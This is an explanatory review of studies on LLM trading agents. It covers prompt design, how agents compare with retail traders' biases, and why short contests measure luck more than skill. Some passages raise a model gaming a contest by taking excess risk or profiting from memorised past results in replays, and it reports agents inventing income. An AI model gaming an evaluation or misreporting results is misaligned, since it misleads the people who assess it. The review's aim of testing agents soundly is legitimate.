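Better instructions may improve results more than warnings do. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested three ways of asking chatbots to pick Spanish shares. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, four chatbots scored every company in the Ibex 35 index. A fixed rule then bought the five highest-scoring shares and sold short the five lowest-scoring ones.

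The simple prompt asked which shares would beat the market and left the method to the chatbot. The structured prompt specified 12 measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio and recent news sentiment, with a weight for each. In the third approach, people checked the answers to the structured prompt and had the chatbot correct its mistakes. The table shows the average monthly return above the index.

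| Chatbot | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |

The structured prompt beat the simple one by similar amounts for all four chatbots, but it supplied an investment strategy as well as clearer wording. A spreadsheet applying the same 12 measures and weights might have earned as much. The prompt also promised a $1,000 tip for a better answer and threatened a penalty for a bad one, and the effect of these incentives can't be separated from that of the rest of the prompt.

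The third column doesn't isolate the effect of wording either, because people corrected the chatbots' answers, which contained many errors. One chatbot calculated a weighted score of 0.71 when the right answer was 0.56, and some treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign when the prompt's method counted it as a good one.

Ten months is also a short test. The chatbots correctly predicted whether a company would beat or trail the index 55.4% of the time with the simple prompt, only slightly less than the 57.9% with the structured prompt and 57.1% after human review. For each chatbot, the structured prompt added about nine correct predictions out of 350. The much larger gain in returns came from the ten shares in each month's portfolio, where a few big price moves can change the average.

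### Is sensitivity a form of control?

A defender of these systems could argue that users want agents to follow instructions. An agent that kept the same leverage whatever its user asked for would be useless to a cautious investor and dangerous to one with little money. On this view, Monk Mode's smaller losses and the close match between requested and actual leverage are signs that the agents work as they should.

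The reply is right about instructions, so a large change in behaviour after a change of prompt isn't by itself a fault. But a change caused by the length of a list or the type of chart is still a fault. Control is also of little use if users can't predict whether a slider setting or a written instruction will prevail. For limits that matter, such as maximum leverage, software that rejects orders over the limit is safer than a prompt that asks the agent not to place them.

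An agent could follow instructions closely and still ignore irrelevant presentation, but testing for this requires replaying the same market situation many times. Researchers would change only the presentation in some replays, only the instructions in others, and nothing in the rest. Without the unchanged replays, they couldn't tell whether new wording caused a different trade, because agents often change their trades even when the prompt stays the same, as the Qwen models did in most of DXRG's replays.

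## Do agents make the same mistakes as human retail traders?

Agents make some of the same mistakes as retail traders, who are individuals trading their own money. They tend to buy after sharp price rises, and some trade too much. They show little sign of the best-known human error, selling winning positions too early and keeping losing ones too long. In one direct comparison, agents on a crypto platform did worse than people, but the comparison covered only a few days and the people sampled may have been unusually successful.

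### How do people do?

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%. Over six years, $10,000 grows to about $19,100 at the most active traders' rate and $26,900 at the market's. They argue that overconfidence can explain why people trade so much despite the cost.

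Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, usually lose money. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) ranked Taiwanese day traders by their results in one year and tracked them through the next. The top 500 earned 0.38% a day after fees in the second year, so a few people did have lasting skill. But less than 1% of all day traders could reliably make a profit.

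*Day trading for a living?*, by Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, followed people in Brazil who began day trading stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who kept going for at least 300 days, 97% lost money and only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller. The researchers found no evidence that people learned with practice. Costs explain only part of the losses, since only 11% of these traders were ahead before costs, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the research.

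Leverage is another common danger. In 2018, ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price changes. Average losses ranged from €1,600 to €29,000 per investor. The EU then limited leverage on these contracts, with a maximum of 2 for cryptocurrencies, according to The Irish Times' *Europe restricts leverage on CFDs to protect retail investors*. In February 2026, ESMA said that perpetual futures probably fall under the same rules, according to MFSA's *Circular on ESMA Public Statement Identifying Derivatives within the Scope of CFDs* (2026). The typical agent on DXRG's futures platform used leverage of 5, two and a half times the cryptocurrency limit.

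The typical user does somewhat better in prediction markets, at least over short periods. Pew Research Center (2026) examined 11,989 Polymarket accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026. About 44% made money, and the typical account spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post their own offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. The Prediction Arena harness only let agents accept existing offers, so they could not use the method that successful human traders tended to use.

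The table compares the share of human and agent accounts that were in profit. The figure for Polymarket's whole record comes from an earlier version of the study by Akey and colleagues, as reported by Edelstein (2026).

| Traders | Period | Share ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid retail traders (DXRG's sample) | One week | 53% |
| DXRG's futures agents | One week | 15% |
| DX Terminal Pro agents | Three weeks | 16% |
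| Polymarket users | Six weeks | 44% |
| Polymarket users | Whole record | About 29% |
| European retail accounts in contracts for difference | Varied | 11–26% |
| Brazilian day traders who persisted | At least 300 days | 3% |

These shares are hard to compare because the periods differ so much. Suppose a trader's average daily loss is a tenth of the standard deviation of the daily results, and each day is independent. Over n days, the expected loss grows in proportion to n but the effect of luck only in proportion to √n, so:

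chance of being ahead = Φ(−0.1 × √n)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The chance of being ahead is 41% after five days but 4% after 300. The Brazilian traders may therefore have been no worse than people who have a 41% chance of being ahead after five days.

By the same reasoning, the result for DXRG's futures agents looks very poor, with only 15% of accounts ahead after seven days. For so few to be ahead, the average daily loss would have to be about four times as large relative to the standard deviation. But the agents all traded in the same market, so one bad week could also have put most of them behind.

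### Agents against people on the same exchange

Barton and colleagues compared DXRG's agents with retail traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange that supplied the prices for the agents' trades. The comparison periods ended on 15 August 2026.

| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money (four days) | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per trade (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
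| Median holding time (four days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts ahead (one week) | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| Trades that bet on a rise | About 78% | About 60% |

Chance could easily produce the nine-point gap in win rates. If all the trades were independent, the agents' 41% would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and the gap would be more than three times that. But trades made on the same day depend on the same market movements, and Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

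The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the human traders did, so a few days of falling prices would have hurt the agents more. This would explain part of the gap even if both groups were equally good at picking individual trades.

Most of the agents' accounts were simulated, which probably made their results look better. However, an agent paid 0.11% in fees to open and close a position, which is more than the gap in median returns. Fees alone could explain the gap if the agents' figure includes them and the human figure doesn't.

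The human sample is the biggest weakness. Barton and colleagues took it from a leaderboard, which may overrepresent successful traders. They describe the sample as 1,961 traders with between $1,000 and $100,000 in their accounts, but the weekly comparison covers 4,828 human accounts, so it must use a different group or count accounts in another way.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents trade worse than typical retail traders. It is much clearer that the agents lost money, since none of the platform's users were ahead when DXRG checked on 12 July.

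### Do agents trade too often?

Among five of the six models that traded on Kalshi in Prediction Arena, those that traded more tended to lose more, as human retail traders do. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro traded more and lost more than GLM-4.7, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.2. The rank correlation between the number of trades and the size of the loss is 0.9 for these five.

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, traded the least and lost the most. Including it reduces the correlation to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues explain that it placed fewer but larger bets, mostly on the weather, and was usually wrong.

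The evidence on frequent trading from the first season of Alpha Arena was also mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro made over five times as many trades as Qwen3-Max, the winner, and lost more than half its money. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer trades than Qwen3-Max and still lost 31%.

DXRG's futures agents did better on positions they held longer, with a median return of +0.23% on those held for more than a day and −0.15% on those held for less than an hour. This doesn't prove that the agents should have held their positions longer, because traders often set their stop closer to the entry price than they set their target. Losing trades then tend to close sooner than winning ones, so the trades that last longest include more winners.

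The households in Barber and Odean's study did badly mainly because frequent trading raised their costs without improving their returns before costs. Costs explain less of the agents' losses, since DXRG's futures agents would have lost money even if trading had been free.

Agents and people may also trade frequently for different reasons. A person decides when to look at the market, while a harness may prompt an agent for a decision every few minutes. Nof1 found that its agents traded too much in early runs and changed the prompt to encourage fewer trades. If a new prompt can fix overtrading, the cause may have more to do with the agent's task than with overconfidence.

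### Buying what has just gone up

People often buy stocks that have recently caught their attention. Barber and Odean explain this as a search problem in *All That Glitters* (2008). An investor can buy any of thousands of stocks but usually sells only those they already own, and the median household in the data owned fewer than three. Attention therefore affects what people buy more than what they sell.

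Customers of one large discount broker made nearly twice as many purchases as sales of shares with unusually high trading volume, compared with only 1.2 times as many across all shares. Barber and Odean found a similar imbalance for shares that had just fallen sharply, so people were not only buying shares that had risen. Professional investors, who often use computers to narrow their search, were the least affected.

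Investors can lose money by buying shares that catch their attention. Barber and Odean describe a study of the Shanghai stock exchange in which individuals bought heavily the day after a share hit its upper price limit. The price returned to its earlier level within ten trading days, and a small group of professionals profited at the individuals' expense.

DXRG's futures agents also chased rising prices. They opened positions 2.46 times as often as expected by chance after the price had risen more than 0.75% in an hour. On average, the price moved 1.37% in the four hours before an agent entered and −0.07% in the four hours after, a change not clearly different from zero. When the agents bought after a sharp rise, the contracts they picked did 0.08% worse over the next hour than randomly chosen ones.

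Barton and colleagues also found that chasing was associated with lower returns in DX Terminal Pro, their earlier memecoin tournament. Each additional percentage point a token had moved in the agent's favour over the previous four hours was associated with a return about 0.04% lower.

This is good evidence of chasing, but the chasing may not come from the models' own judgement. Many users asked their agents to follow momentum, so some of it may be a human bias passed on through instructions. The prompt on the futures platform also listed the biggest movers, which made agents more likely to choose them.

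An agent's search problem should also be easier to solve than a person's, because software can compare all of the roughly 100 contracts on the platform at every turn, using measures unrelated to recent gains. DXRG could test whether agents chase less with a list based on such measures by giving different lists to randomly chosen agents.

### Do agents sell winners too early?

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning positions at a higher rate than losing ones. Odean (1998) found it in 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Is the Aggregate Investor Reluctant to Realise Losses?*, found that investors in Taiwan were about twice as likely to sell a share held at a gain as one held at a loss. An investor who pays tax on gains would usually do better to favour selling losers, because that postpones the tax.

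The usual explanation is that people hate to admit a loss, but this is disputed. In *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011) found that people are more likely to sell when a gain or loss is large than when it is small. If people simply disliked realising losses, selling should jump as a position moves from a loss to a gain, but they found little evidence of this.

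DXRG's results on exits look at first like a disposition effect. Of 6,400 closed positions, 43.2% were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of opening, and 49.3% of those closed at a loss. Only 13.3% kept at least half of their peak gain.

But an agent that lets a 3% gain turn into a loss has kept a winner too long, which is the opposite of selling it too early. To test for the disposition effect, researchers would have to compare how often an agent closed positions showing a gain with how often it closed positions showing a loss, counting every turn in which it held one. An agent that closed 10% of the gains and 5% of the losses would have a disposition effect about as strong as that of Taiwanese investors. DXRG's exit figures don't include this comparison.

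The missed gains may have come after the agents closed their positions. The 24-hour period starts when a position opens, but the agents' median holding time in August was about two hours. Barton and colleagues don't say whether they stopped counting gains when the agent closed its position. If they didn't, an agent that sold after two hours could appear to have missed a gain that came ten hours later.

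A simple calculation suggests that this happened often. If a price moves at random with an hourly standard deviation of σ, then:

chance of being 3% ahead within 24 hours = 2 × [1 − Φ(3% ÷ (σ × √24))]

The factor of two is there because a price that has reached +3% is equally likely to finish above or below that level. With an hourly standard deviation of 0.7%, the chance of reaching +3% within a day is 38%. Averaged over the six volatility groups in DXRG's data, it is about 42%, close to the reported 43.2%. Over two hours, the average would be only about 6%. The reported figure is therefore roughly what random prices would produce over a full day, even for an agent with no skill, and many of the gains probably came after the agent had sold.

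Comparing the agents with the fixed rule, which closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, gives better evidence that they closed positions badly. The rule beat the agents by 0.39% per position, with a margin of error from 0.21% to 0.57%. Without the liquidated positions, it still did 0.17% better, but the margin of error then reached almost to zero.

This doesn't point to a disposition effect either. The rule helped mostly by preventing very large losses, not by holding winners longer. It also acted automatically, so an agent couldn't delay or override an exit. Fixed orders seem to work well, since Barton and colleagues found no abandoned plans among 131 exits that used them.

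Zhang and colleagues report that agents in Prediction Arena commonly sell winners early and hold losers until the event is decided. Their data only weakly supports this. If agents mainly sold winners early, most early sales should have made a profit, but only 19% to 32% did. Five of the six models won more often when they held a position until the event was decided.

GLM-4.7 fits the description better in one respect, since its largest loss on a settled position was far bigger than its largest win. But it also made money on just 19% of its early exits. The low win rates make a strong disposition effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a weaker one, because spreads and fees can turn an early exit into a loss even when the price has moved slightly in the agent's favour.

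### Chasing losses at a slot machine

Some gamblers bet more after a loss to try to win it back. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They gave six small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, $100 in simulated money to play a slot machine. It paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so every $10 bet lost $1 on average and the best choice was not to play. The models could stop at any time.

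When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet any amount from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%. Larger bets can use up $100 faster, so this difference alone doesn't show that the models chased losses.

Lee and colleagues therefore had three models play with the same maximum bet under two rules, one that required the maximum every time and one that allowed smaller bets. The models went bankrupt more often when they were allowed to bet less, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. GPT-4o-mini, for example, tended to make many moderate bets when it had a choice and kept playing until the losses added up.

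A further test with Llama 3.1 8B separated choosing a bet from choosing again after a loss. With a fixed bet of $70, the model usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose one bet at the start and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose a new bet every round, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games.

The evidence that models raised their bets after losing is weaker. When models could choose how much to bet, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. But this average counts every fall as zero, so a model that alternated between betting 10% and 20% of its money, regardless of whether it won, would show an average rise of 50%. The share can also rise without a larger bet. A model that loses $30 of its $100 and then bets $30 again has gone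 from betting 30% of its money to betting 43%.

The models also took more risk when prompts asked them to set their own profit target. In a second game, these prompts raised the bankruptcy rate from 19% to 36%, and the models raised their target during play in almost half of the games. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect in this game. This suggests that asking an agent to pick a profit target could be riskier than telling it to make as much money as possible.

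No people played these games, so the study can't show whether models chase losses more or less than humans do. Lee and colleagues call the models' choices "addiction-like" but don't claim that the models feel cravings. A slot machine also differs from a market, where a trader can hope to find a profitable bet.

Trading agents have shown fewer signs of loss-chasing. On DXRG's futures platform, an agent's recent profit or loss affected its leverage far less than the user's risk setting. In one KellyBench run, Claude cut its stakes after a series of losses, but in another, Kimi staked everything it had left on its final bet. Newer models might also do better at the slot machine, but these results don't test that.

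### Long shots

Bettors often pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Buyers of the cheapest contracts on Kalshi showed this bias.

Agents do not seem to share a general preference for long shots. At the 2026 World Cup, Claude Opus 4.8 placed most of its bets against the favourite, while Grok almost always backed it. In Lee and colleagues' second game, models normally preferred the least risky of three gambles that all lost money on average. When prompted to set their own goals, they chose the riskiest one 38% to 42% of the time, up from 26% to 32%, although its average loss was no smaller than the safest gamble's.

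*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies Polymarket accounts that repeatedly buy long shots and adds up their gains and losses across all the markets they traded. Doing the same with agents' accounts could show more clearly whether they make the same mistakes as human traders, but researchers would need the price of each purchase as well as the win rates that contests usually publish.

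### Which human biases do agents share?

| Human bias | Evidence from agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trading too often | Heavy traders did worse among five models on Kalshi, but the sixth traded least and lost most | Mixed |
| Buying after a sharp rise | DXRG's agents did so 2.46 times as often as chance, without later gains | Strong on this platform, but the cause is unclear |
| Selling winners early and keeping losers | Most early exits on Kalshi lost money, and DXRG's exit figures don't measure this bias | Weak |
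| Chasing losses | Small models often played on until they went bankrupt, but DXRG's agents didn't clearly raise their leverage after losses | Moderate for the slot machine, weak for trading |
| Overpaying for long shots | Some models often bet against favourites and others rarely did | Weak |

### Failures without a human counterpart

Some of the agents' mistakes come from how the software stores and supplies information, as when the DXRG agent opened 31 positions under a deleted strategy. A person who abandons a strategy may fall back into old habits, but would rarely keep citing it as a current instruction for three weeks.

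Barton and colleagues also found agents that reported income from funding payments on a platform that paid none. An agent could hold a losing position because it counted this invented income as offsetting the loss.

The agents also had trouble with their notes. About two thirds of their 77,269 memory operations were attempts to condense the notes, and 40% of those attempts made the file longer. Agents that saved notes more often tended to earn less, with a correlation of −0.20. The notes may have misled them, or agents that were losing may have written more.

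Invented information was also common in DX Terminal Pro, appearing in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. In turns where agents only observed the market, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. Some of these errors should be easy to prevent, because software can delete old instructions and check an agent's claims about its income against the account record.

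## Is profit a good measure of decision quality?

Profit is a poor measure of decision quality over the few weeks that most contests last, because luck and general market movements can easily affect profit more than an agent's judgement does. It becomes more informative over several years, or over many hundreds of unrelated bets. In a short test, researchers can learn more by comparing an agent's decisions with those a random or very simple trader would have made in the same situations.

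### The case for profit

Models can't memorise tomorrow's prices, and no judge has to grade a trade. Markets are also unlikely to become too easy, because competition gets harder as other traders improve. Bitcoin Magazine quoted Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, calling markets "dynamic, adversarial, open-ended, and endlessly unpredictable".

An account balance also reflects the whole chain of decisions. In *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna, Nazari (2025) argued that markets combine prediction and action under real risk. An agent will lose money if it forecasts well but stakes too much, or if it writes a correct staking formula and never runs it, and a forecasting quiz would not reveal either fault.

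Zhang and colleagues add that some wins are better evidence of skill than others. Winning on a contract bought at 99 cents shows almost nothing about skill, but an agent that buys at 20 cents and wins has disagreed with the market and been right. A single such win is still weak evidence, because a 20-cent contract should pay out one time in five even if the price is exactly right.

An agent's account balance may be objective, but it doesn't show whether the agent made money through good judgement, good luck or simply owning assets that rose. A live contest also can't be rerun, so a model released next year can never trade on the same days as this year's models.

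### How long does skill take to show?

The Sharpe ratio, or return relative to volatility, gives a quick answer. Over T years, a trader's expected total excess return grows in proportion to T, but the standard deviation of that total grows only in proportion to √T. Dividing one by the other gives the expected t-statistic, the number of standard errors by which the result exceeds zero:

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √T

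Analysts usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they dismiss luck as an explanation. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 will average a t-statistic of 2 after four years, and so has about an even chance of exceeding it by then. For an 80% chance, the trader needs nearly eight years. The first season of Alpha Arena lasted 17 days, which gives the same trader an expected t-statistic of about 0.2.

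A contest also draws attention to its winner, who is likely to have been lucky. Suppose six accounts are traded without skill or costs, and each has an annual volatility of 100%. Over 17 days, each return has a standard deviation of about 21.6% (100% × √(17/365)). The highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the best account should gain about 27%. Qwen3-Max won the season with a gain of 22%, which is less than this average.

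The assumed volatility isn't extreme. The six actual returns had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, which would correspond to an annual volatility of 160% if luck alone separated the accounts. But accounts that hold the same coins rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the expected gain of the best account falls from 27% to 19%.

The average result is somewhat better evidence than the winner's. The six accounts lost 28% on average, which would be about two standard errors below zero if they were independent. Costs or bad trades therefore probably hurt the group as a whole, but this conclusion is less certain because the accounts weren't fully independent.

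By the same arithmetic, if every account doubled its volatility to 200%, the best one should gain about 55% instead of 27%, still without any skill. An agent whose only goal is to finish first could therefore game the contest by taking more risk than a sensible investor would.

Event contracts can provide evidence faster. Suppose an agent pays 50 cents each for contracts that are worth 55. Its average profit of five cents is about a tenth of the standard deviation of a single bet, which is about 50 cents. After n independent bets, the expected t-statistic is 0.1 × √n, so it reaches 2 after 400 bets. An agent could place that many in a few weeks, but this calculation holds only if the bets are independent, and bets on tomorrow's temperature in several American cities are correlated.

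### Identical agents with different results

An experimenter can measure luck directly by running the same agent more than once. Barton and colleagues did this with identical prompts, and the results differed by about $3,500. That is more than a third of one agent's $10,000 starting account, although the $3,500 may be a total over several accounts. They conclude that any smaller difference between two prompts in the same test is noise.

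Small changes in timing had a similar effect. Barton and colleagues ran three pairs of identical set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in each pair one made money and the other lost it. The first pair ended at −$88 and +$21, the second at +$17 and −$38, and the third at +$9 and −$75.

If skill explained much of the difference in agents' results, those that did well in one period would tend to do well in the next. On DXRG's futures platform, the rank correlation between agents' results in two successive periods was 0.018, which is practically zero.

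*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found much the same with shares. It ran six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through replays of the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. When only the random seed changed, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 replay were only 8.7 points apart. If the differences between runs are roughly normally distributed, single runs of six identical models would typically span about 12 points. Some of the models' figures are averages of several runs, which should narrow the range, but 8.7 points is still weak evidence that one model was better than another.

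The six models that traded real money on Kalshi in Prediction Arena ranked differently in the contest's two phases. Zhang and colleagues give each model's return for the first phase and for the whole contest, so we can calculate its return for the second.

| Model | 12 January–14 February | 15 February–9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% |
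| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% |

The models' ranking almost reversed between the first phase and the second, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The two models that lost the most in the first phase lost the least in the second. Zhang and colleagues call the change a partial reordering because they compare the first phase with the final standings, which include the first phase's results.

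With only six models, a correlation this strong could arise by chance. The models with large early losses may also have traded less afterwards, which would have reduced their later losses even if their forecasts did not improve. Either way, better results in the first 34 days did not carry over to the next 23. Zhang and colleagues attribute the final differences to accuracy and risk discipline rather than luck, but GLM-4.7 finished first despite ranking only fourth by the share of settled positions it won.

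### Why count days instead of trades?

A contest with thousands of trades can offer less evidence than it seems to, because a single event can affect many trades. If an agent buys ten cryptocurrencies in the morning and the whole market falls at noon, it has ten losing trades from one event.

Trades made on the same day have correlated results, so, like opinions with correlated errors, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two is 0.3, 20 trades in a day provide about as much evidence as three independent trades (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3)), and 400 trades over 20 days provide about as much as 60.

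Without a correction for this overlap, Barton and colleagues' margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, their 6,400 closed positions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones (6,400 ÷ 2.5²). Those positions came from 47 days of trading, so adding more agents or trades on those days would have improved the evidence only slightly.

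They solve this by treating the trading day as the unit of evidence. One way is to draw 47 days at random from the 47 available, allowing repeats, and keep all the trades from each day drawn. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average result depends on which days were in the sample. If agents hold positions for several days, neighbouring days share some of their results, so researchers should draw blocks of consecutive days instead.

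Correcting for trades made on the same day can change a conclusion. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents run by the authors' company, Hygentra. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, mostly simulated trades in crypto. The best agent earned 0.88 percentage points more per trade than the worst, but after the correction, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

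### Profits that come from the market

Even a long and profitable record may not show skill. An agent that holds shares for a year in which the market rises by 20% will probably make money even if it picks them badly. Analysts therefore split a return into the part that comes from exposure to the market, the part from favouring certain kinds of shares, such as recent winners or volatile ones, and a remainder, often called alpha, that they attribute to picking individual shares.

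Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, did this for ten models in a replay of the Chinese stock market from January 2024 to April 2026. The test, KTD-Fin, gave each agent prices but no news, and replaced company names and dates with codes. For each day, the researchers estimated how much of every share's return came from the whole market and from nine characteristics, such as momentum and volatility. They added up the remaining returns on the shares each agent held. The table shows five of the ten models.

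| Model | Total return | From share picking | From the market | From style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8% | +0.2% | +35.0% | +16.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3% | −0.7% | +41.8% | +29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9% | −14.9% | +40.0% | +11.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4% | −38.5% | +38.3% | +23.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7% | −77.8% | +32.1% | +22.0% |

Claude was the only model whose choice of shares added to its return, and the gain of 0.2% is practically zero. The other nine models would have done better with different shares that had the same general characteristics. Without this breakdown, the five models that beat the index's return of 36.9% in the study's main results would look skilled.

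In Zhu and colleagues' results, return was a fairly good guide to which models picked better shares. The rank correlation between return and share picking across all ten models was 0.83. The models had similar exposures over more than two years, so share picking was the main difference between them. Zhu and colleagues say that the two rankings differ sharply, and GPT-5.5, for example, came second on return and sixth on share picking. But GPT-5.5 is an unreliable example, because its return was 61% in the main results, which use the median run, and 37% in the breakdown, which averages the runs.

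Return is a worse guide to decision quality when agents hold very different amounts of stock. In Wang's replay of 2022, a fund tracking the S&P 500 fell by 18.6%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did best of the six models with a gain of 1.4%. Its beta, which measures how strongly an account moves with the market, was 0.01, so it came first by staying almost entirely out of a falling market. That may have been good judgement or just caution, and one run isn't enough to tell which. In 2020, when the market fell and then recovered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with a gain of 25.4%.

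Across Wang's 91 runs, exposure to the market and to three styles accounted for 78% of the typical return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the return that those exposures don't explain. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of data gives alpha a standard error of about seven percentage points. The average alpha across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to 0.1%.

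An agent can also make a profit because of which shares it is allowed to trade. Wang's agents could trade 56 companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund, because a list of today's large companies leaves out those that shrank. An agent picking at random from that list would probably have beaten the index.

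### When the best decision is not to trade

In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information. An agent with sound judgment then has no reliable way to profit, and since every trade costs money, it does best by not trading. On Polymarket, Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades and finished ahead of the other five models that used real money.

Profit doesn't show whether an agent that places no bets judged the market well. Arcee's Trinity model placed no bets in two of its three KellyBench runs, and Grady and colleagues report that it had failed to find the betting tools or use them correctly. An agent that studied the odds and decided that no bet was worthwhile would have had the same return.

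KellyBench's minimum of one bet per matchday discourages agents from not betting, but it doesn't create opportunities for profit. Grady and colleagues describe the Premier League as one of the world's most efficient betting markets. Their agents bet at the final odds before kick-off, which may reflect that day's line-ups before the agents can see them. An agent could therefore use its data perfectly and still lose money. The losses show that the agents didn't beat these odds, but not how much better an ideal agent could have done.

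Profit is a better measure of decision quality when some prices are known to be wrong. An experimenter can arrange this in an artificial market by setting some contracts too cheap and pricing the rest correctly. A good agent should buy the cheap ones, stake more where the error is larger and leave the others alone. Since the experimenter knows each contract's true value, they can judge a purchase by that value instead of by how the contract happened to pay out. But this wouldn't test whether an agent can find mistakes in real prices.

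### Replays that give away the answers

Researchers can repeat a replay of past events, but it may reward memory instead of judgement, as GPT-5.4's recollection of a Burnley result in KellyBench shows. Grady and colleagues doubt that the agents exploited such knowledge. They would expect an agent exploiting it to keep changing its rules at convenient moments, but they did not see this, and all the models lost money on average. This is reasonable evidence against large-scale cheating, but a model could have profited from a few remembered results and still lost money overall.

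Wang measured how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered about past share movements by having it estimate, without market data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

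Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding names and dates, as Zhu and colleagues did with codes. They tested the codes by asking ten models to identify the shares and dates behind 200 examples. None of the models named the right share on its first guess more than 3% of the time.

Hiding company names and dates changed Step-3.5-Flash's explanations more than its returns. When the model could see the names, it justified trades with remembered facts that weren't in the data, such as a company's position as the leading liquor brand. When it saw only codes, it relied on recent returns and volatility. Its median return was negative in both cases, at −2.1% with real names and dates and −1.8% without them.

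A replay can also reveal the future through its news feed. Many backtests match headlines to share prices by date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. close may see a headline from 4:05. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when matched by date, but that profit came entirely from the timing error. When Wang used the exact publication times and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

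### Grading the strategy

Researchers can also grade how an agent reaches its decisions. Grady and colleagues asked experts from quantitative betting funds to write a 52-point marking scheme for KellyBench. The scheme awards points for steps such as adjusting for newly promoted teams and allowing for the risk that a pattern in past data is a coincidence. Staking the full Kelly amount earns one point, and staking a fraction of it earns two.

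| Bettor | Share of points | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Human with football modelling experience | 73.1% | +5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | −11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | −7.9% |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | −51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | −89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | −66.0% |

Runs with higher scores tended to have better returns. About 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points went broke, compared with about 55% of those that scored five or fewer. Part of this relationship is built in, because the scheme rewards cautious staking, which also makes ruin less likely. The scheme may also favour methods that the experts already use, which would help a human bettor with a similar background.

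A better test of the marking scheme is to change an agent's strategy and see whether its results improve. In the three runs where Claude could see the scheme, its score rose to 55.0% and its returns improved. This suggests that the scheme rewards useful practices, but Claude's returns in ordinary runs varied so widely that three runs are too few to be sure.

### Does following the rules help?

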